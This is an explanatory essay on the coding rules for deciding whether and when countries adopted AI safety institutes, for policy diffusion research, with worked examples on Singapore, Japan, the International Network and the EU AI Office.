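# How to decide whether and when a country has adopted an AI safety institute

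## What is being counted, and why does the counting rule matter?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems for safety risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. TIME reported a year later that the institutes were meant to give each government the technical capacity to judge the newest models for itself. Other governments followed within months of the summit. To explain why the idea spread, a researcher must first decide which governments adopted it and when.

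Most of the institutes combine research, model testing and guidance for companies and the public. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the typical annual budget at around $10 million and the British institute's at about £50 million. The better established institutes had 20 to 30 staff at the time. The American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the British one inside a ministry, the South Korean one inside a government-funded research organisation, and Singapore's inside a university centre. Unlike the others, the European Union's counterpart, the EU AI Office, also has regulatory powers.

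### The Network

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and commended efforts to "create or expand public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". The UK government published their declaration as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The wording on institutions is loose enough that a government could satisfy it by enlarging an agency it already had, whatever that agency was called.

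The membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed before the group first met. According to CSIS, the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya as the last of the initial members in September 2024, and Germany and Italy were left out. The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the meeting listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the American institute as first chair. By then, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B.

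Even the network's launch has two possible dates. NIST released its fact sheet on 20 November 2024 and described the meeting as taking place "today". *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members' mission statement published by the Government of Canada, puts the gathering and the launch on 21 November. A one-day difference doesn't affect any analysis, but rival dates for the institutes themselves are months and sometimes years apart.

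In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a refocus on the science of evaluation and named the United Kingdom Network Coordinator. The membership stayed the same, and the British institute AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance document on best practice. The Network was still active in November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies singled it out in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a way to make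 evaluation results comparable.

A country's membership of the Network does not establish whether it has an institute. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS observed that Kenya and Australia, both members, had yet to say clearly whether they would set one up. Germany, by contrast, signed in Seoul, did not become a member, and formally decided to establish an institute on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

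### What a diffusion study is

Political scientists use the term "diffusion" to describe how a policy or an institution travels from one government to another. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 25 years of this research in a leading journal on American state politics. They count adoption as diffusion only if one government's decision raises or lowers the odds that another will act. Governments that merely do the same thing at about the same time are acting in parallel. This distinction is hard to apply, and 30 of the 79 articles they classified studied the adoption of policies without any measure of influence between governments.

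A diffusion study needs a list of units (such as states or countries), an event that counts as adoption, a date for each event, and a model of who adopts when. The usual model is event history analysis, which a 1990 study of state lotteries introduced to the field. The researcher gives each unit one row per period, coded zero before adoption and one in the period of adoption. Matthews and Boehmke note that a single policy in the American states may produce hundreds of zeros and two or three dozen ones. Nobody appears to have published a diffusion study of AI safety institutes. Such a study would have fewer ones, perhaps about ten, so one wrong date would matter more.

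The risk set is the group of units that could adopt in a given period and have not yet done so. The hazard is the share of the risk set that adopts in that period. Suppose there are 20 countries and two adopt in the first period. The hazard is 2/20, or 0.10, and those two leave the risk set. If three of the remaining 18 adopt in the second period, the hazard is 3/18, or about 0.17.

A second researcher might read the same documents and conclude that one of the three later countries had adopted in the first period.

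| Coding | Period | Risk set | Adoptions | Hazard | Cumulative adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| First researcher | 2 | 18 | 3 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Second researcher | 1 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Second researcher | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.12 | 5 |

Both end with five adopters out of 20. But the first researcher finds a rising hazard, which is roughly what you would expect if each adoption encouraged the next, while the second finds a falling one, which fits better with a single push that wore off. With numbers this small, either pattern could be chance. The list of units also matters. A third researcher might accept the first one's dates but believe that only ten of the 20 countries have the expertise to run an institute. If all five adopters are among those ten, the hazards become 2/10 and 3/8, or 0.20 and 0.38, which are double and somewhat more than double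 the original figures.

### Five ways an institution can spread

Researchers try to identify the mechanism behind a curve of adoptions, and Matthews and Boehmke name four main ones. In learning, a government examines what happened elsewhere, weighs the benefits and risks, and adopts because it finds the evidence persuasive. In emulation, which they call imitation, it copies a peer or a leader because of who that government is, without much regard to results. In competition, it adopts because it fears losing investment, talent or influence to a rival that has already adopted. In coercion, a more powerful government or a higher authority pushes it to adopt through law, money or pressure.

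The fifth possibility is a common shock, a single event that moves many governments at once without any of them influencing the others. By Matthews and Boehmke's test this would be parallel action, not diffusion, yet it can produce the same curve. The distinction is hard to apply to the AI summits. South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit, and CSIS expected that France might do the same at the Paris summit of February 2025. A summit gives every government a reason to announce something on the same day, which looks like a common shock. But it also brings ministers together with colleagues who already have an institute, which is a very good setting for emulation.

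Researchers mostly try to separate the mechanisms by looking at the order in which states adopt. According to Matthews and Boehmke, the great majority of diffusion studies infer influence from this order. If a state adopts sooner when more of its neighbours have adopted, the researcher concludes that the neighbours influenced it. Some scholars have found more direct evidence by asking officials which states they watch or by comparing the wording of laws. Without such evidence, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the adoption dates, so errors in the dates can lead to wrong conclusions about causes.

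### The coder's decisions

A coding rule is a written instruction for turning facts about a country into a value in a dataset, such as "adopted in May 2024". For AI safety institutes, the coder makes four separate decisions, though people who appear to disagree about one are often disagreeing about another.

A counting rule has to specify which units could adopt an institute. The Network's list mixes nine countries with the European Union, and one of the nine, France, is also a member state of the Union. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) counts the European Union as a country when it describes government bodies "from ten countries". That is acceptable in a press notice, but someone coding a dataset has to know whether a European institute counts once, 27 times or not at all. The Network's membership list is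 official and short, but a study confined to members leaves out nearly all the governments that chose not to act, so it has nothing to compare the adopters with. If the study instead includes every member of the United Nations, the risk set fills up with states that were never likely to build such a body, and the hazard falls towards zero.

The next decision is which bodies count as institutes. The Network's members described themselves in their mission statement as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so some of them are not institutes in name. A coder may require the name, a legal form, a minimum of technical work, or some combination of these, and published counts differ partly for this reason.

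The coder must then choose which event counts as adoption. It could be the announcement, the legal creation of the body, the start of its operations, its government's entry into the Network, or the point at which some body, whatever its name, performs the relevant functions. These events can fall close together. The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and had it operating in early 2024, by CSIS's account. In Germany, the formal decision came in June 2026, before there was much of an organisation, and two months later Pralle and colleagues wrote of "virtual beginnings". Germany's adoption date is therefore June 2026 if the coder counts the formal decision, but later if the coder requires staff or a published evaluation.

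The last decision is whether and when adoption ends. Most diffusion studies treat adoption as final, though Matthews and Boehmke point to work on policies that governments later reversed or abandoned. The question arises for the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) pointed out that the change removed "safety" from the name. By November 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

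Whether the United States still has an AI safety institute depends on the counting rule. If the rule requires the name, US adoption ended in 2025, and the United Kingdom's has ended too, since its body is now the AI Security Institute. If the rule requires published work, US adoption may have lapsed in 2026. If it requires only membership in the Network, the United States still qualified in July 2026, when it was on the Network's list. Official documents do not settle the question, because agencies tend to use their current names when describing past events. In February 2026, for example, NIST credited the founding of the Network in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that did not exist then.

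### One country, two dates

Singapore's adoption date moves by almost two years depending on whether the rule counts the founding of the host organisation or its designation as a safety institute. On 1 June 2022 the government announced a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million of public money. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), a release from the country's digital development agency, describes the centre's task as research on "trust technologies", including ways to analyse data without exposing it and methods to verify and explain how AI systems perform. On 22 May 2024 the centre took on the further role of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the university announced in NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The headline says "designated" but the text beneath it says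 "established", which a hurried coder could take to mean that a new organisation had been created.

The earlier date has some support. The organisation is the same one, in the same university, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page still describes the centre's work as funded by a S$50 million grant that began on 1 October 2022, which is another date for the coder to consider. 2022 is a defensible date for when Singapore acquired the capacity, but it looks too early for when the country adopted an AI safety institute. No government had yet announced a body of that name, and the centre's original brief did not mention the safety risks of advanced AI.

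The choice of date for Singapore also affects the analysis of other countries. If the date is June 2022, Singapore is the first adopter in the world, 17 months ahead of the United Kingdom and the United States, and a model that includes the influence of earlier adopters will treat it as a possible influence on both. With that date, a study that begins at the Bletchley summit would leave Singapore out of the risk set because it had already adopted, and so lose one of very few events. If the date is May 2024, Singapore is a later adopter that could have learned from or copied the British and American institutes, and its adoption falls one day after the Seoul Statement.

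## What makes a body an AI safety institute?

Singapore has two possible adoption dates because people can reasonably disagree about when its Digital Trust Centre became an AI safety institute. Similar disagreements arise, less visibly, for most other countries. Governments, researchers and journalists judge whether a body is an AI safety institute by its name, by what its own government calls it, or by what it does.

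The name is the easiest criterion to check, and two coders who read the same website will nearly always agree. But governments rename bodies for political reasons. The British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, so of the three earliest institutes, only Japan's would pass a test based on the name. Names also vary for no important reason. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, illustrate this with environmental bodies: Brazil has a Ministry of the Environment and Climate Change, the United States an Environmental Protection Agency, and France a Ministry for the Ecological Transition.

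A government's own description identifies bodies that the name test misses, such as Singapore's designated centre, and it usually comes in a dated document. For example, Japan's government used its innovation strategy for 2024 to designate its institute as the country's central institution for AI safety, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). But a government can make such a claim without changing anything, and may want to if the claim brings a seat at an international meeting. When the US Commerce Department announced the Network's first meeting, it expected experts from "each member's AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office". This phrase, quoted by Araujo and colleagues, does not specify who decides what is equivalent.

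Under the third test, the coder looks at the work a body does. Most readers want to know whether a government can examine advanced AI itself, and this test comes closest to measuring that. It is also the hardest to apply, because the coder has to find evidence of the work and decide how much is enough.

### The criteria of Araujo, Fort and Guest

The October 2024 report by Araujo and colleagues appears to contain the most detailed published criteria. It was written to describe a new kind of institution, not to build a dataset, and it does not address why that kind of institution spread. The description centres on a "first wave" of three bodies, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, which share three characteristics.

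The British, American and Japanese institutes focus on safety in the sense that governments used the word at Bletchley. They are concerned that people might misuse or lose control of highly capable general-purpose models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They are also part of government. Japan's institute, for example, sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Being part of government gives the institutes money, authority and probably some leverage when they ask companies for early access to models. Finally, they are technical, with specialists at their core. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and the British one hired the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving.

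Araujo and colleagues then name three traits that they regard as "relatively incompatible" with the first wave:

- Catch-all duties for AI. They think that ministries or a group of agencies should handle AI policy as a whole, and that an institute should concentrate on the safety of advanced models.
- Complex bureaucracy, meaning the procedures that an agency needs once it allocates budgets, distributes welfare or fills political posts.
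- Regulatory powers. First-wave institutes test and advise but cannot compel.

These exclusions are partly advice about how to design an institute. The authors think staying out of regulation spares a young institute political fights and makes it easier to work with companies, though they concede that putting technical experts and regulators in one agency could produce better rules. A coder has to ignore this advice, because a country can still have an institute even if its government may be making a mistake by giving that institute legal powers.

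The report also lists three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research is mostly empirical work on how to make advanced systems safer. Standards work covers drafting guidelines and later turning them into official, often enforceable rules. Cooperation means linking governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad. All three involve safety evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could help someone mount a cyber attack or make a biological weapon, whether it can act autonomously, and whether its safeguards hold.

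Of the three institutes, only the British one had published substantial evaluation results by October 2024. The American one had detailed plans and had shown some signs of starting, while the Japanese one had committed to examining evaluation methods. A coder would therefore count three institutes if plans for evaluation work are enough, two if there must be signs that the work has started, and one if substantial results must have been published.

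### From three bodies to seven

In the same report, Araujo and colleagues count seven jurisdictions with "AISI-like" institutions, adding the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada to the first wave. They give three reasons for including the several bodies that are not called AI safety institutes. Other analysts already group these bodies with the institutes because their purposes and histories are similar. Their own governments sometimes describe them as AI safety institutes. They also act as institutes internationally. For example, Araujo and colleagues expected the EU AI Office and Singapore's centre to represent their jurisdictions at the Network's first meeting the following month.

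None of these reasons is a direct test of what the body does. The first relies on other people's judgment of its function, the second is the self-description test, and the third is close to counting Network members before the Network had met. The report therefore uses different methods to reach its figures of three and seven, and a researcher would be mistaken to treat the two figures as narrow and broad versions of the same measure.

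The report is also hard to code from because it is inconsistent about regulatory powers. Its opening summary lists their absence among the fundamental characteristics of an AI safety institute, but the main text describes them as something the first wave has typically avoided so far. A body with legal powers, such as the EU AI Office, is therefore excluded under the summary's version but only atypical under the main text's.

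The other difficulty, which is worse for a diffusion study, is that the paper describes all three first-wave bodies as heavily influenced by the British process that led to the Bletchley summit. This may well be true, but it cannot be part of the definition. If British influence is a criterion for being an AI safety institute, the study will find that every adopter followed Britain because the definition requires it.

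Iyer (2024) misstated the rule in *From Safety to Innovation*, a summary for the website Tech Policy Press, which says that the report concentrates on jurisdictions that explicitly use the term "AI Safety Institute". That rule would have put Canada in the first wave, since the report lists Canada's planned body as an AISI. The authors left Canada out because too little public information was available.

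### The wording agreed in Seoul

Five months before that report, leaders at the Seoul summit used a much looser description. In a statement published by the UK government, they commended public or government-backed institutions that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". They were praising existing work and set no conditions for membership, but their wording is probably the closest governments have come to a shared definition.

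The verb "facilitate" covers a body that only funds or hosts research, and the "and/or" means that one of the three activities is enough. A public research council that had funded a single university project on AI safety would arguably qualify. The leaders put no limit on a body's other duties or powers, so a regulator qualifies as easily as a laboratory. They also referred to AI systems that are commercially and publicly available, and did not mention the most advanced ones. Read literally, that wording would exclude the tests that the British and American institutes run on models before their release, which the leaders surely did not intend.

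### Two ways to build a concept

Political scientists were arguing about definitions of this kind long before AI safety institutes existed. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, criticized researchers for broadening their concepts so that they could compare more countries, which he called conceptual stretching. Researchers who do this cover more cases but say less about them, and less precisely. The problem was pressing at the time because the number of states had grown from about 80 in 1946 and he expected it to reach 150 soon, while the vocabulary of political science still came from the West.

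Researchers can avoid concept stretching by being open about how general their concept is. Mair (2008) explains Sartori's rules with a ladder of abstraction. Researchers climb down to make the concept more concrete and narrow the comparison, and climb up to widen it. For AI safety institutes, the bottom rung might be "a government body that runs its own safety tests on advanced AI", the next "a government body that works on AI safety", and the top "a government body for AI". Each step up brings in more countries. Researchers can legitimately count the bodies on any rung, but they stretch the concept if they count those on the top rung and write about them as if they were all on the bottom one.

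Gary Goertz's handbook *Social Science Concepts* contrasts two ways of combining traits into a definition. The classic way uses necessary and sufficient conditions, so a body belongs if and only if it has every listed trait. The alternative is family resemblance, in which members resemble each other though no single trait need appear in all of them. The idea comes from Wittgenstein, and Mair notes that Collier and Mahon adapted it for comparative politics in 1993. In a dataset, it can become a rule that a body belongs if it has at least *m* of *n* listed traits.

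If a body must have *m* of *n* listed traits to qualify, any two that qualify share at least 2*m* − *n* of them. With a rule of seven out of ten, that is four. With five out of ten it is zero, so two bodies could both count as AI safety institutes and have nothing on the list in common. The Seoul wording combines the two approaches by requiring public backing and any one of three activities. A publicly backed fund for university research and a publicly backed office that writes guidance for companies would both qualify, even though their activities don't overlap.

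In a study with perhaps ten adoptions, requiring necessary and sufficient conditions keeps the cases alike, but one missing trait or document removes a country and with it a tenth of the data. Family resemblance handles incomplete evidence better, but it may group bodies that governments created for different reasons. A model that treats their creation as the same event will then fail to distinguish those reasons.

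Sartori would have preferred the first approach. He held that two things must belong to the same class before anyone can ask which has more of some attribute, or, as he put it, "concept formation stands prior to quantification". He also rejected the idea that researchers can use the data to decide where to draw the line. With an *m*-of-*n* rule, this means they must argue for a value of *m* before looking at the curve it produces.

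### Scoring the first wave

As a worked example, the table below scores the institutes on Araujo and colleagues' nine criteria and adds published evaluations as a tenth. Araujo and colleagues did not assign scores themselves. A 1 means the body had the trait in October 2024, and a 0 means it lacked the trait or the public evidence did not yet show it.

| Trait | UK | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
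| Focus on safety | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governmental | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No catch-all AI duties | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No complex bureaucracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No regulatory powers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Published safety evaluations of its own | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** | **7** |

If all ten traits are necessary, the United Kingdom had the only AI safety institute among the three countries. If the coder drops the requirement for published evaluations, the United States had one too. Japan qualifies only if the coder also drops the requirements on research and bureaucracy. Under a family resemblance definition, which requires a minimum number of traits but no particular one, all three countries qualify at a threshold of seven, and only the United Kingdom and the United States qualify at eight or nine.

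Several of the scores are debatable. The British institute gets a 1 for standards because it developed testing methods that others could use, but it left official standards to a hub led by the Alan Turing Institute. If the trait requires setting official standards, Britain's total drops to nine, and none of the three institutes has every trait on the list. Japan's 1 for safety focus is generous, because the institute's scope in 2024 also included social impact, governance, content and data.

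Japan's score of 0 for bureaucracy is based on the organisation chart in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), a set of slides from June of that year. A council of ten ministries and agencies and five related organisations deliberated on important matters, and a steering committee reported to it. In March 2026, the institute acknowledged the problem in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), calling itself a "virtual organization" whose layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly. By then, twelve ministries and agencies were taking part.

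Published staff numbers are too unreliable for a staff limit to be a good test of bureaucracy, though such a limit might seem more objective. The same status report put the British institute at about 200 people. Two months later, a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Indian Express* put it at roughly 100.

### Does Japan's institute do research?

Research is the hardest entry in the table to judge. When Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute in December 2023, he wanted it to "conduct research on safety evaluation methods", according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. Six months later, the Japan AI Safety Institute stated in its slides that "AISI is not an R&D organization." It would carry out surveys, examine evaluation methods, help to create standards and bring together the work of others.

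Araujo and colleagues expected Japan's institute to adopt tests that other institutes had developed, and they noted that it would not conduct research and development. Yet they placed it in the first wave and listed research among the first wave's core functions. Those two decisions contradict each other if research is a necessary condition, but not if the authors were in effect using family resemblance or regarded surveys as a kind of research.

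The institute's English wording does not settle the matter, because it varies between documents. In 2024 the institute described its job as "conducting surveys on AI safety". The corresponding phrase is "conducting research on AI safety" in the status report of March 2026 and "investigating AI safety" in its slides of July 2026. The status report is a translation that refers readers to the original for accuracy, so the change may only reflect a translator's choice. A coder who searched English documents for the word "research" could record a new function that never existed.

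The Japan AI Safety Institute's work in 2025 is better evidence of change. In June it published an academic paper on known attacks against AI systems, and in September it released an open-source tool, with datasets, that companies can use to run safety tests. In March 2026, when it had about 30 staff and the government planned to double that number, it still listed in-house evaluation capability as a future aim. If the 2025 paper counts as research, Japan's total rises from seven to eight. Under a rule of eight out of ten, its adoption date would then move from February 2024, when the government established the institute, to June 2025.

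The answer also depends on which bodies count as part of the institute. A list of safety projects from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) assigns two of them to formal partners. Automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses, is under the National Institute of Informatics, and work on the principles of adversarial attacks is under RIKEN, a national research institute. A coder who scores the whole partnership gives Japan a 1 for research, while one who scores only the secretariat has to rely on the paper and the tool. The Seoul wording avoids this problem, since the institute clearly facilitates research and develops guidance.

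### Why published counts differ

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted four institutes in 2024 and mentioned the EU's office separately. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay for Carnegie India, counted six. *The New York Times* listed nine countries in May 2026. None stated a rule for inclusion, so the last column of the table is inferred from what each source included and left out.

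| Source | Date | Count | Jurisdictions | Implied rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 2024 | 4 | UK, US, Japan, Singapore | An institute that a government has set up or designated |
| Mohanty and Bharadwaj | June 2024 | 6 | Those four, Canada, EU | As above, plus promised institutes and bodies that act as one |
| Araujo and colleagues, first wave | October 2024 | 3 | UK, US, Japan | Shared traits and British influence |
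| Araujo and colleagues, "AISI-like" | October 2024 | 7 | First wave, EU, Singapore, France, Canada | Similar purpose, self-description or international role |
| The Network, as listed by the Japan AI Safety Institute | July 2026 | 10 | Those seven, Australia, Kenya, South Korea | Membership |
| *The New York Times*, in The Indian Express | May 2026 | 9 | UK, US, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore | "Similar" institutes, without a definition |

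Twelve jurisdictions appear in at least one row, and only the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan appear in all six. Singapore is missing only from the first-wave list, because Araujo and colleagues felt they knew too little about how its centre worked.

Counts of AI safety institutes in mid-2024 range from four to six depending on whether they include Canada and the European Union. Canada's government had promised C$50 million in April but had done little else, so Canada counts if a funded promise is enough. The EU counts if a regulator can act as an institute, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj said the AI Office did. The count of seven adds France, whose evaluation centre had a different name and whose government was more interested in innovation.

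The count of ten adds South Korea, Australia and Kenya to the seven. Canada and South Korea had both publicly promised an institute by October 2024, but Araujo and colleagues counted only Canada. Counting both would have given eight bodies, and counting neither would have given six. Australia and Kenya joined the Network without a clear promise of that kind, so a count of its members partly measures countries' intentions.

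The newspaper's list includes China and India, which are not members of the Network, and omits Kenya and the EU, which are. China and India have bodies that some observers treat as counterparts to AI safety institutes, though Araujo and colleagues excluded China's in 2024, mainly because they saw little government involvement in it. Australia is a member, but a better reason for listing it is that it opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Omitting Kenya makes sense if the reporters wanted an actual institute. Omitting the EU makes sense if they were listing only countries, or only bodies like the British one, which they describe as having no regulatory power.

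South Korea's absence from the list is harder to explain. It belongs to the Network, and its institute has much the same kind of host as Singapore's. No plausible rule would count Singapore but not South Korea, so the reporters probably either overlooked it or never meant the list to be complete.

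## Does the EU AI Office count, and can the EU count as a country?

The European Union is on three of the six lists above. A researcher may leave it out because the EU AI Office does not meet their definition of an AI safety institute or because they do not count the EU as a country, and published lists rarely make clear which. These are separate judgments, since a researcher could accept the Office as an institute but exclude the EU from a dataset of countries, or include the EU and conclude that it has no institute.

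### What the Office is and what it can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. Under the decision, the Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), rather than a separate agency. DG CONNECT had to staff it with officials it already employed.

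Most of the tasks in the decision come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which was still a proposal at the time. The Office was to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots), watch for unforeseen risks, and investigate companies that might have broken the rules. It also had to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of AI and work with start-ups. The term "AI safety institute" does not appear in the decision, although the British and American governments had announced their own institutes less than three months earlier.

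The European Commission presented the AI Office's internal structure on 29 May 2024, with work due to begin on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists AI safety as one of six units, alongside regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society. In 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

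The AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and the fines go up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

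The Office first used these powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent companies legally binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

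### The case for counting it

Araujo and colleagues thought that the Office acted like an institute in many ways. It had an AI safety unit, treated evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, worked directly with other institutes on technical questions and represented the EU in the Network. They still classed it as "contemporaneous to the first wave, but distinct", mainly because it regulates the whole European AI market. They also doubted that it would do evaluation work at the frontier, except as a partner of the British and American institutes.

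The Office's enforcement powers have since strengthened the case for counting it. It can now demand access to models, which the first-wave institutes had to negotiate. If the test is whether a government can examine advanced AI itself, the Office has, on paper, one of the best claims to count of any body in the Network.

### Petropoulos's case against

Alex Petropoulos argued the opposite in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a Centre for Future Generations analysis from September 2024 with a section headed "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute". He pointed out that the Office had the broadest scope in the group and was the only body with regulatory powers. It had also grown out of an existing structure, and the Commission had given it a safety institute's duties only when governments announced the Network. He thought this design was already doing damage, because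 more than 104 days after its launch the Office had neither a head of safety nor a chief scientist. He suggested that it focus on regulation and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

The same brief lists the Office in its main table of institutes and includes evaluations among the Office's activities. A coder using only the table would count the EU, but reading the later section would lead them to exclude it.

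Petropoulos's point about regulatory power is stronger now than when he made it, since enforcement was then almost two years away. But if the coder applies it to powers in use, the Office would qualify until 1 August 2026 and stop qualifying the next day, when it gained the right to demand access to models. A rule that excludes a body for becoming better able to test models is a poor measure of whether a government can test them. A more practical worry is that companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell a research body. German interest groups have used this argument to keep their country's new institute apart from the regulators, according to Pralle and colleagues.

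He is still right about scope, since by Virkkunen's figures a little under 30% of the Office's staff work in the safety unit. But the American institute sits inside NIST, which has many duties unrelated to AI, and nobody excludes it for that reason. A coder could likewise treat the EU's safety unit as the institute and the rest of the Office as its host.

The founding decision only partly supports his claim that the safety duties came later. The label came later, but the decision, made four months before the Seoul summit, already included the tasks of evaluating general-purpose models and watching for unforeseen risks. A strict rule against counting bodies that were designated as safety institutes after they were founded would also exclude Singapore's centre.

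The Commission eventually filled the missing posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse became head of AI safety in December 2025, about 18 months after the Office started work. His background is in digital policy. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has since become lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting. The safety unit has also recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute.

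These appointments resolve the complaint about empty posts but not the broader one about capacity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and a rule that staff must be EU citizens, and reported that at least two people had left the Office for the British institute in 2025. In August 2026, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported a researcher's estimate that about 35 people supervised the most capable models and that the job would probably take more than 150.

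The Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of a named model. The British institute does so regularly, most recently in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network. Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So the EU does test advanced models, but ENISA's testing is weak evidence about the Office.

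Of the ten traits used earlier to score the first wave, the Office as a whole has about four in late 2026. It is governmental, works on standards and cooperates with other institutes, and it does research if its evaluation tools and benchmarks count as research. The safety unit alone has seven, because it is also technical, focused on safety and free of catch-all duties. That equals Japan's total for October 2024 and meets a threshold of seven, which the Office as a whole does not. The weakness of scoring the unit separately is that the Office, not the unit, has the legal mandate and represents the EU in the Network.

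The EU AI Office counts under a rule that requires a mandate to evaluate models or participation in the Network, but not under one that requires published evaluations or excludes bodies with regulatory power.

### Four ways to count the Union

If the coder accepts the Office, they must then decide which unit in the dataset has adopted an institute. Two policy databases record the founding decision as the act of a single body. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted European Commission Decision on the Establishment of the European AI Office* labels it "supranational" and dates it to 24 January 2024. AGORA's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* lists the European Union as enacting it on 21 February. A diffusion study has to place the Union in a risk set next to its own members, which these databases don't have to do because they list laws and decisions.

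The table below compares four treatments. To keep the arithmetic simple, it counts every member of the Network as an adopter and adds Germany. A stricter count might exclude Kenya, but that would not change the difference between the treatments. Eight of the adopters are countries outside the EU, and two, France and Germany, are EU states with bodies of their own. The starting list of units is the 193 UN members, which include all 27 EU states.

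| Treatment | Adopters | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the EU and keep its members | 8 + 2 = 10 | 193 | 5.2% |
| Count the EU as one unit in place of its members | 8 + 1 = 9 | 193 − 27 + 1 = 167 | 5.4% |
| Credit all 27 members | 8 + 27 = 35 | 193 | 18.1% |
| Count the EU as one unit, and members when they found their own bodies | 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 | 193 + 1 = 194 | 5.7% |

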